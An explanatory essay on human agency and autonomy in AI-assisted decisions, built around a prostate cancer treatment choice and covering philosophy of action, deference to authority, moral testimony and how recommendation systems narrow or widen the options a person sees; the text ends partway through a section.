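# Human Agency in AI-Assisted Decisions

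## What human agency is and how a decision can be divided into parts

Human agency is the capacity to make a choice for one's own reasons and to carry it out. The idea goes back at least to Aristotle, and it matters in medicine, law and politics, where the consequences can depend heavily on whether a person chose something or it happened to them. It now also applies to the use of artificial intelligence (AI). Doctors, judges, insurers, welfare officials and people using chatbots at home make AI-assisted decisions, in which they look at a score, ranking, draft or recommendation from a machine before they decide. Whether the person deciding ends up with more agency or less depends largely on which part of the decision the machine is used for.

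### One man, four treatments

Suppose a 62-year-old man has cancer that has not spread beyond his prostate. He has four options. A surgeon can remove the prostate. A radiotherapy team can aim beams at it from outside the body over several weeks, usually alongside hormone-blocking drugs. A doctor can implant radioactive seeds in it (brachytherapy). Or the man can leave the cancer alone and have regular checks, mainly blood tests for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), with treatment later if the cancer seems to be growing. His doctor enters his results into an AI system, which scores the four options and ranks surgery first.

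The AI system is imaginary, but the choice is common and there are good figures on it. In *Functional and quality of life outcomes of localised prostate cancer treatments*, Lane, Donovan and colleagues (2022) followed 2,565 men in a British trial called ProtecT. Some of the men agreed to have their treatment assigned at random, and others chose it themselves. Six years later, the men reported the following.

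| Treatment | Erections not firm enough for intercourse | At least one incontinence pad a day | Urinating at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 53% | no change since diagnosis | 38% |
| Surgery | 85% | 20% | 22% |
| External radiotherapy | 74% | 1–3% | 36% |
| Implanted radiotherapy | 52% | 1–3% | 25% |

About 35% of the men already had erectile trouble at diagnosis, so age accounts for some of the trouble shown in the first column. External radiotherapy also affected the bowel. At six years, 10% of the men who had it had some faecal incontinence, compared with 4% of the monitored men. The bottom row is the least reliable, because only 77 men had implants and all of them had chosen the treatment.

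*From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* (Rodríguez-Parras, Román-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports the 15-year results for the men whom the trial randomised. Prostate cancer had killed 3.1% of the monitoring group, 2.2% of the surgery group and 2.9% of the radiotherapy group, differences that chance could easily produce. The cancer had spread in 9.4%, 4.7% and 5.0% respectively. Over a third of these men had more than low-risk disease, and their monitoring relied on blood tests without the scans that doctors use now, so the figures do not transfer directly to a low-risk patient today. For suitable men with confirmed low-risk cancer, surveillance has become the preferred first step. NICE's *Quality statement 2*, which sets a standard for care in England, has doctors offer it first to the lowest-risk group, with surgery or radiotherapy as possible alternatives if surveillance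 is not suitable or not acceptable. The word "acceptable" leaves room for the patient's own judgement. Survival figures do not settle the choice, because a man who cannot live with an untreated cancer has a reason to choose surgery whatever those figures show.

### Acting for a reason

Most philosophers now approach agency through the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry calls their shared view the standard conception. On this view, to act is to do something that is intentional under at least one description, which typically means doing it for a reason.

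Suppose you turn on a light and, by doing so, alert a burglar you didn't know about. Anscombe and Davidson count this as one event with two descriptions, intentional as "turning on the light" and unintentional as "alerting the burglar". Because the event is intentional under some description, it is your action, and so alerting the burglar is something you did, though you didn't mean to. If somebody had tickled you in your sleep and your arm had flown up and hit the switch, the light would still have alerted the burglar, but you would not have done anything.

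AI-assisted decisions produce many burglar cases. Suppose the system scores implants low because of a mistake in the man's records, and the doctor accepts the ranking and recommends surgery. The doctor intentionally recommends surgery and, by the same act, unintentionally steers the man away from a treatment that might have suited him better. The doctor is an agent throughout, but has a poor understanding of what that act amounts to.

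Davidson had a definite view of what a reason is. It consists of a desire for some end and a belief that the action will serve that end, and this pair must also cause the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry illustrates the causal part with Larry, who goes to the barber. Larry wants a haircut. He might also want a bottle of cream soda, which the barber happens to sell. Either desire would make sense of the trip, yet he went for the haircut, and Davidson's explanation of that "for" is that the wish for a haircut is what moved him. The man with prostate cancer may likewise have two considerations in favour of surgery: he wants the tumour out of his body, and surgery came top of the list. Nobody can tell from his signature on the consent form which of them moved him. (Whether a choice that rests on the ranking alone is still his own is a separate problem, about deference.)

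Getting what one wants is not enough for agency, even when the desire helps cause the outcome. Davidson imagined a climber holding another man on a rope, who wants to be rid of the weight and knows he could do so by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His desire caused the movement that satisfied it, but he did not let go on purpose. The desire therefore has to cause the action in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out what the right way is. Others have tried, for example by requiring that the intention keep guiding the movement. Some philosophers drop the causal theory altogether and keep the standard conception, which does not depend on it. In a hospital version of the problem, a clerk's error books a patient for the operation he had privately settled on. The outcome matches his wishes, but nobody would say that he had exercised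 a choice.

### What is special about human agency

*Intentional agency* (O'Brien, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of agency by comparing a cat with a child. The cat is stalking a pigeon but retreats when it sees a dog. The hungry child reaches for an apple but leaves it when she notices a friend's frown and thinks that the apple belongs to the friend. Both pursue a goal and adjust to obstacles, but only the child treats a fact as a reason, sees that more than one course of action is open, and regards herself as someone who could be making a mistake. Choosing between cancer treatments requires the child's kind of agency, and three philosophers have argued that it requires more.

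In 1971, Harry Frankfurt located the difference in the structure of the will. People have desires about their desires, and the kind that matters most to him is the second-order volition, a wish that a certain desire be the one that moves you to act. Pomona College course notes on Frankfurt's paper go through his examples. A doctor who treats addicts may want to feel their craving to understand it, without ever wanting it to make him take the drug. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. An unwilling addict has a second-order volition because he wants the craving not to be what moves him to act. When it moves him anyway, he can say that a force other than his own did so. A "wanton", Frankfurt's word for a creature with no second-order volitions, acts on whichever desire is strongest. The man in the cancer clinic resembles the unwilling addict if dread pushes him towards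 surgery while he wishes it had no part in his decision.

One difficulty is that second-order desires are also desires. Gary Watson pointed out that a person can feel as estranged from them as from first-order desires, and if each level needs approval from the level above, the result is an infinite regress.

Michael Bratman (2000), in *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, identifies reflecting on our motives, making plans and policies, and seeing ourselves as lasting through time as core features of human agency. Some of these policies are "self-governing", meaning they fix what a person will count as a reason when deliberating. The man might have a settled policy of giving great weight to being able to go on working and little weight to statistics about what happens after eighty. On Bratman's account, such a policy has the missing authority to represent the man's own standpoint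 because it connects his life over the years, which a passing mood does not do.

Monitoring illustrates this because it is more a plan than an event. In ProtecT it meant a PSA test every three months in the first year and then every six to twelve months, with a review if the level rose by half within a year. Of the 1,135 monitored men, 15% went on to have surgery and 13% external radiotherapy within six years. A man who switches because his PSA has jumped is carrying out his plan. A man who switches after a bad night, regrets it and switches back is doing what Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, calls shuffling. He may govern himself at each moment and still govern himself less over the whole period. Bratman adds that keeping to a plan despite conclusive new reasons against it is mere stubbornness.

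David Velleman thought the standard account had a deeper problem, because it mentions a desire, a belief and a movement but leaves out the person. It seems possible to disown any particular motive, as the addict does, and when a disowned motive causes a movement, the person has not thereby acted. He therefore looked for a motive that nobody could disown without ceasing to be an agent, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. University of Notre Dame course notes on his 1992 paper raise a good objection. Perhaps no agent can lose the desire to act for *some* reason, but that desire doesn't help an agent choose between two competing sets of reasons. The desire to act for the *best* reasons could help, but people often lose it while remaining agents.

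Alfred Mele defends the simpler view. He replies that desires do not deliberate or decide, so no desire could literally play the part of the agent; the agent is just the human being who acts. In his view, the addict does take part in what he does, though defectively. The standard theory is meant to explain intentional action in general, so it does not fail by lacking an account of action at its finest.

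Mele's reply seems the better starting point for thinking about AI, mainly because it allows for degrees of agency. A patient who glances at a ranking and says yes has clearly acted, so it is more useful to ask what was defective in the patient's participation, such as too little information, a priority that wasn't the patient's own, or haste. Frankfurt and Bratman then help describe participation without such defects.

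### Agency, autonomy, liberty, control and the feeling of control

Writers on AI often conflate agency with several related ideas. One is autonomy, or self-government, which requires more than agency does. A man driven to surgery by dread exercises agency, because he acts intentionally and for a reason, but he lacks autonomy, because he is ruled by a motive he rejects.

The bioethicist Søren Holm, in the 2024 lecture slides *AI in medicine*, defines liberty by the whole set of choices available to a person and autonomy as the freedom to choose within that set. A person can have liberty without agency. A man delirious with fever, in a hospital that offers all four treatments, has every option open but temporarily cannot choose among them.

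Control over outcomes is separate from agency. Davidson wrote that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature". A man may choose monitoring to protect his sex life, fully understanding the choice, and still be among the 53% six years later. He exercised agency in choosing, but he could not control his own ageing.

The last part is the feeling of being in control, which psychologists call the sense of agency. According to one influential account, the brain predicts the result of each movement and compares the prediction with sensory feedback. A match produces the feeling, and a mismatch disrupts it. The psychologist Daniel Wegner gathered evidence that people can feel in control when they are not, and can be in control without feeling it. He also concluded that conscious intentions precede our actions but do not cause them. Philosophers have strongly criticised that conclusion,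 but the first claim can be true without it. For example, a patient may feel that appointments and letters swept him into radiotherapy, even though he asked questions, weighed the answers and agreed at each visit.

The remaining pairs come apart too:

| Pair | A case in which they separate |
|---|---|
| Autonomy and liberty | The hospital offers only surgery and external radiotherapy, and the man chooses between them by values that he has thought through. |
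| Autonomy and control over outcomes | He picks surgery after long reflection, to stop the cancer spreading, and it spreads. |
| Autonomy and felt control | A slanted leaflet has formed his preference, and the choice feels entirely his. |
| Liberty and control over outcomes | All four treatments are open to him, and none can guarantee that he will stay continent. |
| Liberty and felt control | The clinic has quietly stopped doing implants. He turns them down, unaware of this, and feels as free as ever. |
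| Control over outcomes and felt control | He credits his new diet for a steady PSA that would have been steady anyway. |

For AI, the rows on felt control matter most in practice. If a survey asks patients or doctors whether they felt in charge while using a system, their answers are evidence about that feeling but may be weak evidence about what the other rows cover.

### Competence, authenticity and other people

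Philosophers usually divide the conditions for autonomy into two sets, competence and authenticity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes competence as including rational thought, self-control and freedom from serious self-deception, and authenticity as acting on desires and values that are in some sense one's own. The man fails on competence, at least for the moment, if he mistakes a score of 82 beside "surgery" for an 82% chance of cure. He fails on authenticity if he understands every number but is acting on a priority that somebody has planted in him.

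Authenticity is the harder of the two to define. Frankfurt's test is whether the person endorses the desire on reflection. It runs into the regress described above, and manipulation can also defeat it, because whoever has tampered with a person's desires may have tampered with the reflection as well. Some philosophers, including John Christman and Mele, therefore ask how the person came to hold the value. That seems the right sort of question to ask about a value someone acquires while using a machine, though critics doubt that it avoids all the earlier problems.

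Neither condition demands perfection. Any usable notion of basic autonomy has to count most adults as autonomous, because so much depends on that status, including protection from other people's paternalism. A person can also lack autonomy in only one part of life, like an addicted smoker who otherwise runs his life well. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, argue that a person can likewise lose autonomy in the field where an AI tool gives advice and keep it everywhere else. They add that some of these losses do little harm. For example, a programmer who can no longer write code unaided may get more done with the tool than before. They worry far more about people losing control of their decisions and values.

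Feminist philosophers have objected to accounts that make the autonomous person look solitary, and their alternative is called relational autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* entry distinguishes a causal version from a constitutive one. The causal version, which few would deny, holds that parents, teachers, friends and lovers give people the abilities they need to govern themselves, and that bad relationships can stunt those abilities. The constitutive version holds that relations with others are part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana holds that a person under severe outside constraint lacks autonomy, however she came to be there, because she has no real power over the direction of her life. Andrea Westlund holds that autonomy partly consists in being ready to answer to others, in conversation, for one's commitments.

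Much of this debate centers on Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband likes and moves cities for his job. She seldom forms interests of her own, counts them for less than his when she does, and is perfectly content. By Frankfurt's test she appears autonomous, since she identifies wholeheartedly with her deference, and many feminists count that against the test. But a theory that denies she is autonomous because of what she prefers risks denying autonomy to anyone whose way of life the theorist dislikes. Westlund's version avoids this because the wife's autonomy depends only on whether she could answer for her way of living if someone challenged her.

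In the clinic, the man talks things over with his wife, a nurse and a friend who had the operation. If the causal version is the whole truth, these people are useful, and a well-made program might one day give the same help. If Westlund is right, answering to them is part of governing himself, and he misses that part when he consults a ranking alone, however accurate it is. Her account leaves open whether answering to a machine could count.

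### Who decides and who lives with the result

The decision-maker is the person who uses the AI to decide, and the affected person is the one whose life the decision concerns. When a doctor uses an AI system to help treat a man with cancer, the doctor is the decision-maker and the patient is the affected person. Buijsman and his co-authors note that research on AI and autonomy has mostly dealt with affected people, such as job candidates screened by an algorithm, and they focus instead on decision-makers. Both need attention because the same tool can help one and harm the other. For example, a ranking of treatments may improve the doctor's advice but limit which options the patient hears about.

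The roles also divide differently across settings. A prisoner seeking parole is affected by the decision but doesn't make it. The cancer clinic involves two linked decisions, the doctor's about what to recommend and the man's about what to accept. If he goes home and types his biopsy report into a chatbot, he has both roles.

### The parts of a decision

The distinctions above suggest how to divide a decision into parts. Liberty depends on having options. Competence requires judgement and, over the years, the skills that keep judgement sound. Authenticity requires values of one's own and some protection from influences that distort them. Carrying out a choice requires authority.

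The man's *options* are the treatments he knows about and can get. Evidence shapes this list before any AI does. ProtecT did not randomise anyone to implants, and NICE's comparison of ten-year survival covers surveillance, surgery and radical radiotherapy but gives no separate figure for implants. A system built on such data could easily rank implants last, or leave them out, because these figures are missing.

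*Judgement* is working out what each option would probably lead to. In the table, 20% of surgical patients were wearing pads at six years, but those men were aged 50 to 69 at diagnosis, 99% of them were white, and they had open operations. The doctor has to estimate how far that figure applies to a 74-year-old Black man whose surgeon uses a robot, and may draw on the system's help or disagree with it.

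The man's *values* determine whether halving the risk of spread is worth a much higher risk of impotence. Estimates of those risks don't measure how much he minds each outcome, and two men with identical tumours can reasonably answer differently. Holm observes that most AI advice in medicine rests on a fixed ranking of interests, often an implicit one. A patient who ranks them differently may never see the option he would have wanted, and may not realise that a value built into the system removed it.

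*Outside influence* is anything external that affects his judgement or values, such as the doctor's tone, his wife's fears or the placement of surgery at the top of the screen. Much of it is welcome. For example, his friend's account of life after the operation gives him reasons that he can weigh. Manipulation instead bypasses his judgement, as when someone chooses a red warning colour to frighten him.

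Then somebody must have the *authority* to act. The man can refuse any treatment. The doctor can set the ranking aside, unless hospital rules or an insurer make that difficult, and a surgeon can decline to operate. A patient with excellent information and clear values can deliberate, but he cannot act on a preference for another treatment if the insurer will pay only for the top-ranked one.

*Skills* belong on the list because people make similar decisions repeatedly. The doctor will see hundreds more such patients in the coming years, perhaps some on days when the system is down or plainly wrong. On those days the doctor will need to be able to weigh biopsies and side effects without its help, and only practice maintains that ability. The patient also has something to learn, because monitoring lasts for years. A man who has learned to read his own PSA results will be better placed to decide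 at the tenth check than one who has only ever looked at a green or amber light.

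## When relying on a machine's advice leaves the choice one's own

Suppose the man with prostate cancer signs the consent form for surgery because the AI system ranked surgery first, and for no other reason. He acted intentionally and nobody forced him, yet many people would feel that the choice was not really his. What troubles them is deference, which means adopting another's judgement because it is theirs, without weighing the reasons oneself. The argument against it has three steps:

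1. A choice is fully one's own only if one has weighed the reasons for it.
2. Someone who adopts an AI's recommendation has not weighed them.
3. So the choice is not fully theirs.

The word "fully" makes the conclusion modest enough to be consistent with Mele's point that someone who takes part defectively still acts. But both premises are open to serious objections.

### Doctors, maps and Raz's service conception

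People seldom weigh the reasons for what they do. A woman with pneumonia takes the antibiotic her doctor prescribes without knowing why the doctor chose it, and a visitor to a strange town follows a map. If these choices didn't count as their own, very few choices would. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, compare medical consent with buying a house. Besides talking to the estate agent, a sensible buyer looks at property websites, asks relatives who have bought homes and pays for legal advice before buying. Allen and colleagues call this help scaffolding and, like the relational theorists, count it as part of autonomy.

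A narrower requirement is that people weigh the reasons themselves only when the question is a moral one. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff held a strict version in 1970. He thought that every rational person has a duty to act on their own moral assessment each time, and concluded that nobody should ever do something merely because an authority commands it.

Joseph Raz's answer to Wolff is the most useful for thinking about AI. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His main idea, the normal justification thesis, appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) entry. Under this thesis, a person normally has authority over someone who would comply better with the reasons that already apply to him by treating that person's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Raz calls his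 account the service conception because, on this view, an authority exists to serve the people under it.

The account also holds that directives should rest on reasons that the people who receive them already have, and that a directive then replaces those reasons in their thinking. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) illustrates this with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. The board has already considered the fun and the danger, so a member who accepts its authority does not weigh them again each time she sees an inflatable slide for sale.

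If Raz is right, insisting on one's own judgement can be a mistake by one's own standards. A man who wants to stay alive and continent, but would misjudge his chances of either, may serve those aims better by following a well-tested system. Raz also observes elsewhere that automatic processes are often better than reasoning at getting people to do what they have reason to do. A driver who brakes before thinking is an example.

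Raz's test for authority carries over to machines only in part. He was writing about practical authorities, which impose duties, whereas a doctor's diagnosis gives a patient a reason to believe something. Most AI recommendations resemble the diagnosis. Stephen Darwall gives the example of a client who would earn more by following a financial adviser's instructions. The client may be foolish to ignore them but does not have to answer to the adviser for doing so. Raz's test can therefore show that following an AI is sensible without showing that anyone owes it obedience.

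Thomas Christiano gives a harder case. George, an opponent of the Nazis, agrees to run their chemical weapons factory because he knows he will run it badly and so slow production. He serves his own reasons best by doing as the Nazis direct, yet it seems perverse to say that they have authority over him. Nathan Adams suggests adding that an authority must be trustworthy and must recognise the responsibility that comes with its position. A machine might be trustworthy, but it is hard to see how a present-day ranking system could recognise a responsibility, so the hospital or company behind it would have to do so instead.

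Another objection concerns how completely a directive should replace one's own reasons. Raz allowed people to set a directive aside when it is clearly wrong, but otherwise wanted them to stop deliberating. Travis Quigley argues that, for obedience to the state, a breakable habit of obeying automatically will probably lead to better results than shutting out competing reasons. That seems right for software too. A driver should stop when the road ends in a lake, but otherwise follow the navigation without rethinking each turn.

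### Where deciding for oneself counts for more

Under Raz's independence condition, people should follow someone else's better answer only when getting the matter right is more important than deciding it for themselves. Even if a team of government psychologists could pick better friends for Alf than he would, he should still choose his own. The same may be true of a present for a parent. A friend with better taste could suggest a better gift, but part of the point is that the son or daughter chose it.

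This exception preserves part of the demand that people weigh their own reasons. In some matters, weighing them is part of what makes the choice worth having, and a correct answer from another source does not replace it. In others, the weighing has little value. For example, Placani's yacht club member loses nothing by leaving decisions about water toys to the board if she doesn't care about them.

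Cancer patients face both kinds of question. Few have any stake in working out a radiation dose themselves, but whether to live for years with an untreated tumour is much closer to Alf's friendships. Many questions fall in between. Raz conceded that sometimes nobody can compare the value of deciding well with the value of deciding for oneself, and that in those cases it is undetermined whether one should defer. This is an uncomfortable result for a theory of authority, but it may be accurate for patients, since two reasonable people with the same disease can want very different amounts of say in their treatment.

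### Choosing whom to trust

People who adopt an AI's recommendation may still have weighed reasons for doing so. They may not have compared surgery with radiotherapy, but they may have considered carefully whether to trust the system, and choosing an adviser is itself an exercise of judgement. On one reading of Raz, deference is compatible with autonomy because a person can reflect and conclude that, for a certain class of decisions, he will do better by not reflecting each time.

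On a more radical reading, a person acts well so long as the authority reliably connects his actions with good reasons, even if he has never thought about the authority or the reasons. That may be enough for good conduct, but it is not enough for agency. Even if the clerk who booked the right operation by mistake did so every time, the patients would still not have chosen their operations.

So the trust needs grounds, and Raz agreed. He wrote that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about who has authority, since otherwise their belief in it is "haphazard". Placani doubts that they often can. To check whether an adviser improves their decisions, people need some independent idea of what a good decision would be, and Raz says little about how to form that idea. Drawing on Margaret Martin, Placani also describes a tension between continually assessing whether an authority is doing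 its job and setting aside the reasons needed to assess it.

How serious this is depends on the feedback a person gets. A driver learns within the hour whether the route worked. The man with cancer gets one treatment and may wait fifteen years for the result, and even then he will not know how the alternatives would have gone. He must rely on studies of other patients, or on a doctor who has read them. Such studies can still be good evidence, but somebody has to look for them.

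People are also poor judges of whether they have done the thinking themselves. Research that Allen and colleagues cite found that people rate their own understanding of a subject more highly when they believe experts understand it, provided they think they can access the experts' knowledge. People with a chatbot on their phones nearly always think they can, so they may sincerely report that they weighed the reasons for a choice when they only had access to them.

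### Whether a machine can do part of one's own thinking

A bolder reply to the claim that the person has not weighed the reasons is that the machine's weighing may count as the person's own. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. They argued that when he looks up an address, the notebook does what memory does for other people, so some of his beliefs extend beyond his skull. Clark returned to this idea, known as the extended mind thesis, in 2025 to discuss generative AI, which produces text and images.

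The blog post *Reclaim your extended mind* quotes the four features of Otto's notebook on which the case rested. Otto uses the notebook constantly, can easily get at its contents, and automatically accepts what he reads there. Each item is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past.

A chatbot on a phone can have the first three features, but a new recommendation lacks the last, past endorsement. Otto wrote down the address himself, so his notebook records his own earlier judgement, but the man in the clinic has never endorsed the ranking on the screen. Clark and Chalmers were themselves unsure whether past endorsement was necessary. Clark has also stressed, as *Enacting Media* points out, that outside devices matter because they complement what brains can do alone, so it need not be a problem for his view that a chatbot does more than store information. But if past endorsement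 is not necessary, it is hard to explain why a belief that somebody else slipped into Otto's notebook would not be his too.

Isaac Record and Boaz Miller raise a different problem. Responsible use of a complicated technology requires checking it, which seems incompatible with trusting it automatically. Allen and colleagues answer that people check their own memories all the time without noticing, and stop to think only when a recollection feels fuzzy or clashes with another. Skilled users develop a similar sense of when a machine's output looks wrong. This is a good answer for a radiologist who has read thousands of scans alongside the same program, but the choice in question is the patient's, and a man facing his first cancer has had no chance to develop that sense.

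In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coin the word "midtended" for work that a person and a generative system produce together, which lies between what the person intends from within and what an outside process adds. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* draws instead on distributed cognition, which studies how people and tools share the work of thinking. A student might set the goal, write the prompt and interpret the reply, while the system supplies the text. With either approach, one can ask which part of the work the person did.

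Even if the extended mind thesis were true, it would not settle whether the ranking is the patient's own. Frankfurt's unwilling addict disowns his craving, though it is clearly inside his head. Likewise, the ranking could be part of the patient's mind without his endorsing it.

### Why moral advice seems different

Most people are comfortable deferring to others on facts. In *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, Davia and Palmira begin with Luc, who asks Sarah where Tartu is and believes her when she says Estonia. It would seem odd if he asked her whether eating meat is wrong and believed her answer just as readily, without hearing her reasons.

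In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) explains the oddity by distinguishing knowledge from understanding. Somebody who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reasons, supply the reasons for the conclusion, and do both in similar new cases. Being told "it is wrong" may pass on knowledge but not these abilities. Hills adapts Kant's example of a shopkeeper who gives the right change. If he does it only because somebody told him it was right, he does the right thing, but he isn't responding to the reasons that make it right, and his act lacks moral worth.

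Robert Howell accepts that a person can gain moral knowledge by deferring, but he worries about character. A moral belief adopted through deference may be unconnected to the person's feelings and other beliefs. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014), he also shows that, despite this worry, it might almost always be right to defer, because the alternative is to risk doing wrong. It would still have been better to reach the same view oneself.

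The opponents have good cases too. Karen Jones describes Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at spotting subtle instances of it. When the women around him call a man sexist and he cannot see why, he should believe them. David Enoch argues more generally in *Moral Deference* that people have a duty to reduce their risk of doing wrong, so they must sometimes defer to someone who judges better. Matheson (2017) notes in *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* that deferring about etiquette or a legal defence seems fine, which counts against a general ban on taking other people's word about what one ought to do.

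Paulina Sliwa suspects the examples are misleading. Someone who has to ask whether killing innocent people is wrong is alarming because he didn't already know. On disputed questions such as meat-eating, reliable advisers are hard to identify, and that difficulty would make deference unwise on any subject. Other people who ask may be dodging responsibility. Davia and Palmira offer the related explanation that people who defer on moral matters are usually deferring to an equal, not an expert. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, rejects the leading explanations, including those based on understanding, virtue and autonomy, but still thinks moderate suspicion of moral testimony is correct.

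The disagreement matters less for AI than it might seem, because on either view the reasons behind a verdict are more valuable than the verdict. If Hills is right, a person who takes a moral verdict from a chatbot lacks the understanding that would make the act fully hers. If Sliwa is right, the person needs good grounds for thinking the chatbot reliable on that question, and such grounds are scarce on contested questions. Hills does not object to advice that one assesses critically, so on her account a person may ask a chatbot for the considerations on each side.

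### Danaher's worry about passive lives

Repeated deference to machines may be harmful overall even if each act of deference is harmless, as John Danaher argued in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* (2019). A moral agent is someone who can act responsibly, and a moral patient is someone whose interests count and whom others can help or harm. Ordinary adults are both. Danaher fears that as machines do more, people will become less able and less willing to act as responsible agents, and will end up mainly as recipients of the benefits that machines produce. He considers this a threat to the foundations of liberal democracy, which presupposes citizens who can and will take responsibility. His argument is arguably strongest when the machines are excellent, since people have little reason to take back a task that a machine does well.

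One reply is that handing over some tasks can make room for others. A patient who lets software track his PSA may spend the appointment discussing whether he can bear to keep waiting. Another reply is that dependence is not new. Everyone begins life being cared for, and most people end it that way, but they are still agents in between. A third reply, based on Raz's theory, is that following a machine serves people's agency if it helps them act on their own reasons.

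These replies weaken the prediction that reliance will make people passive, an empirical claim that depends partly on what happens to their skills. They do less to answer the worry that reliance accumulates. Raz's main test applies to one kind of decision at a time, so a person could pass it every time while gradually leaving himself little to decide. Raz's independence condition helps, but only if people notice which decisions they want to keep for themselves.

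### A driver, a patient and a marriage

A driver following a navigation system shows that a choice can be a person's own even if she hasn't weighed the reasons for it herself. She has barely considered the route, but she chose the destination, has seen the system work many times, and would stop if the road were flooded. Unless she cares about the journey itself, she has no reason to prefer a route she planned herself. The choice to take that road to her sister's house is therefore hers in every important sense.

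When a patient tells the doctor to decide, it is less clear that the choice is still his own. He may have good reasons to delegate: he knows the doctor, he is exhausted, and he understands that there are several treatments. If he adds that he would accept a somewhat higher risk of the cancer spreading to avoid incontinence, the doctor can choose according to the patient's priorities. If he says nothing about what he values, the doctor has to guess, and the decision to delegate is more clearly the patient's own than the choice of treatment. If the doctor simply passes on an AI ranking, the patient's reasons for trusting the doctor's judgement do not automatically extend to a program he has never heard of.

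Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband, it answers yes, and she leaves because of the answer. Her case is close to Alf's. Much of the value of such a decision lies in her making it, and no track record could show that the chatbot gives good advice on such decisions, because nobody can observe how the other life would have turned out. The chatbot has only her account of the marriage, which she may have written after a quarrel. The question is partly moral, since she may have promises to keep and children to consider. It also depends on what she wants, about which she has evidence nobody else has.

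In the same conversation, the chatbot might instead have asked what would have to change for her to stay, and she might have realised she had been waiting for an apology she no longer wanted. Allen and colleagues, writing about patients, describe this as helping people make their values precise enough to apply. If she then leaves for that reason, the choice is hers, although she would not have reached it alone.

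### Tests of ownership

The original argument fails as it stands, because people can own choices without weighing the reasons for them, and because some people who follow an AI have weighed many reasons. Four narrower tests withstand the objections. Agency comes in degrees, so failing one of these tests weakens a person's ownership of a choice but doesn't always remove it.

- **Whose ends does the advice serve?** The recommendation should rest on reasons the person already has and would stand by on reflection. A ranking built to reduce a hospital's costs fails this test even if it happens to suit the patient.
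- **What are the grounds for trust?** The person needs some evidence that the adviser is reliable on this kind of question. Fluent prose is not such evidence, and neither is the feeling of having understood.
- **Would a plain mistake have stopped them?** People can follow advice from habit and still own what they do, provided the habit would break when something was obviously wrong. This test is demanding for beginners, who may be unable to recognise a plain mistake.
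- **Can they answer for the choice at the level it calls for?** For a route, "the map is usually right" is a complete answer. Where deciding for oneself counts for more than deciding correctly, the person should be able to explain the choice in her own words and say what would have changed her mind.

The man who agreed to surgery because the system ranked it first might pass the second test, if his doctor had told him how well the system performs. He would have trouble with the last test, because if asked why he would rather risk incontinence than live with a slow-growing cancer, he could only cite the ranking.

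## How AI shapes the options a person sees

Before the man who could only cite the ranking began to compare treatments, the system had already determined which ones he would compare. Thinking harder would not have solved this problem. A system produces a recommendation by finding options, discarding some and ranking the rest, and each step can narrow or widen a person's choice.

### From seven treatments to two

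Suppose the hospital's system starts with a *search*. It goes through guidelines, trial registers and hospital records, and finds seven possible treatments for a cancer like his. He has heard of four. The others are freezing the tumour, heating it with ultrasound, and a trial of a new drug at a hospital forty miles away. If a treatment is missing from those sources, no later step can add it.

The system then *filters* the seven options. One rule drops whatever the hospital doesn't provide, which removes freezing, ultrasound and the trial. Some filters protect patients, for example by removing a treatment that the man's other illnesses would make dangerous, but this one mainly suits the hospital. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a mathematical study of how a group can consent to limits on its options, considers a preliminary selection that excludes only indefensible options. Such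 a selection would keep the drug trial in the next county, but the hospital's rule removes it, and nobody asked the man to agree to a filter.

Next, the system *ranks* the remaining four by a score that combines predictions with somebody's view of which outcomes matter most. It also sets a *default*, which is what happens if nobody changes anything. If the referral form arrives with surgery already ticked, the doctor has to change the form to send the man anywhere else. Finally, the system *leaves things out*. The screen has room for only two treatments, so the system shows surgery and external radiotherapy. The man will not read about monitoring or implants there, although nobody ruled them out.

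Leaving options out is the hardest step to notice. A patient can argue with a ranking or untick a box, but he can't object that a treatment is missing if he has never heard of it. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research organisation RAND, makes the same point about AI in general in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026).

With different settings, the same steps could give the man more choice than he would have had without a computer. His doctor may never have heard of the drug trial, but a search can find it. A filter can apply the man's own rule. If he wants nothing with more than a 5% risk of needing pads, a filter using the ProtecT figures removes surgery, the system's first choice, and keeps the other three options. If he cares most about erections, a ranking by that outcome puts implants and monitoring almost level at the top and surgery last. The default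 could be a second appointment, and the shortlist could end with a link to all the other options.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that such tools, which it calls "choice engines", could help consumers overcome missing information and their own biases while preserving their autonomy, though the engines might have biases too. Boudreaux says his own agency has grown in many ways because he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to make. He also writes down his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

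### What happens to people's choices when an agent makes them

*The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies that tested whether AI narrows choice. They examined distinctiveness, which is higher when a person's choices are less popular with others, and diversity, the range of one person's choices.

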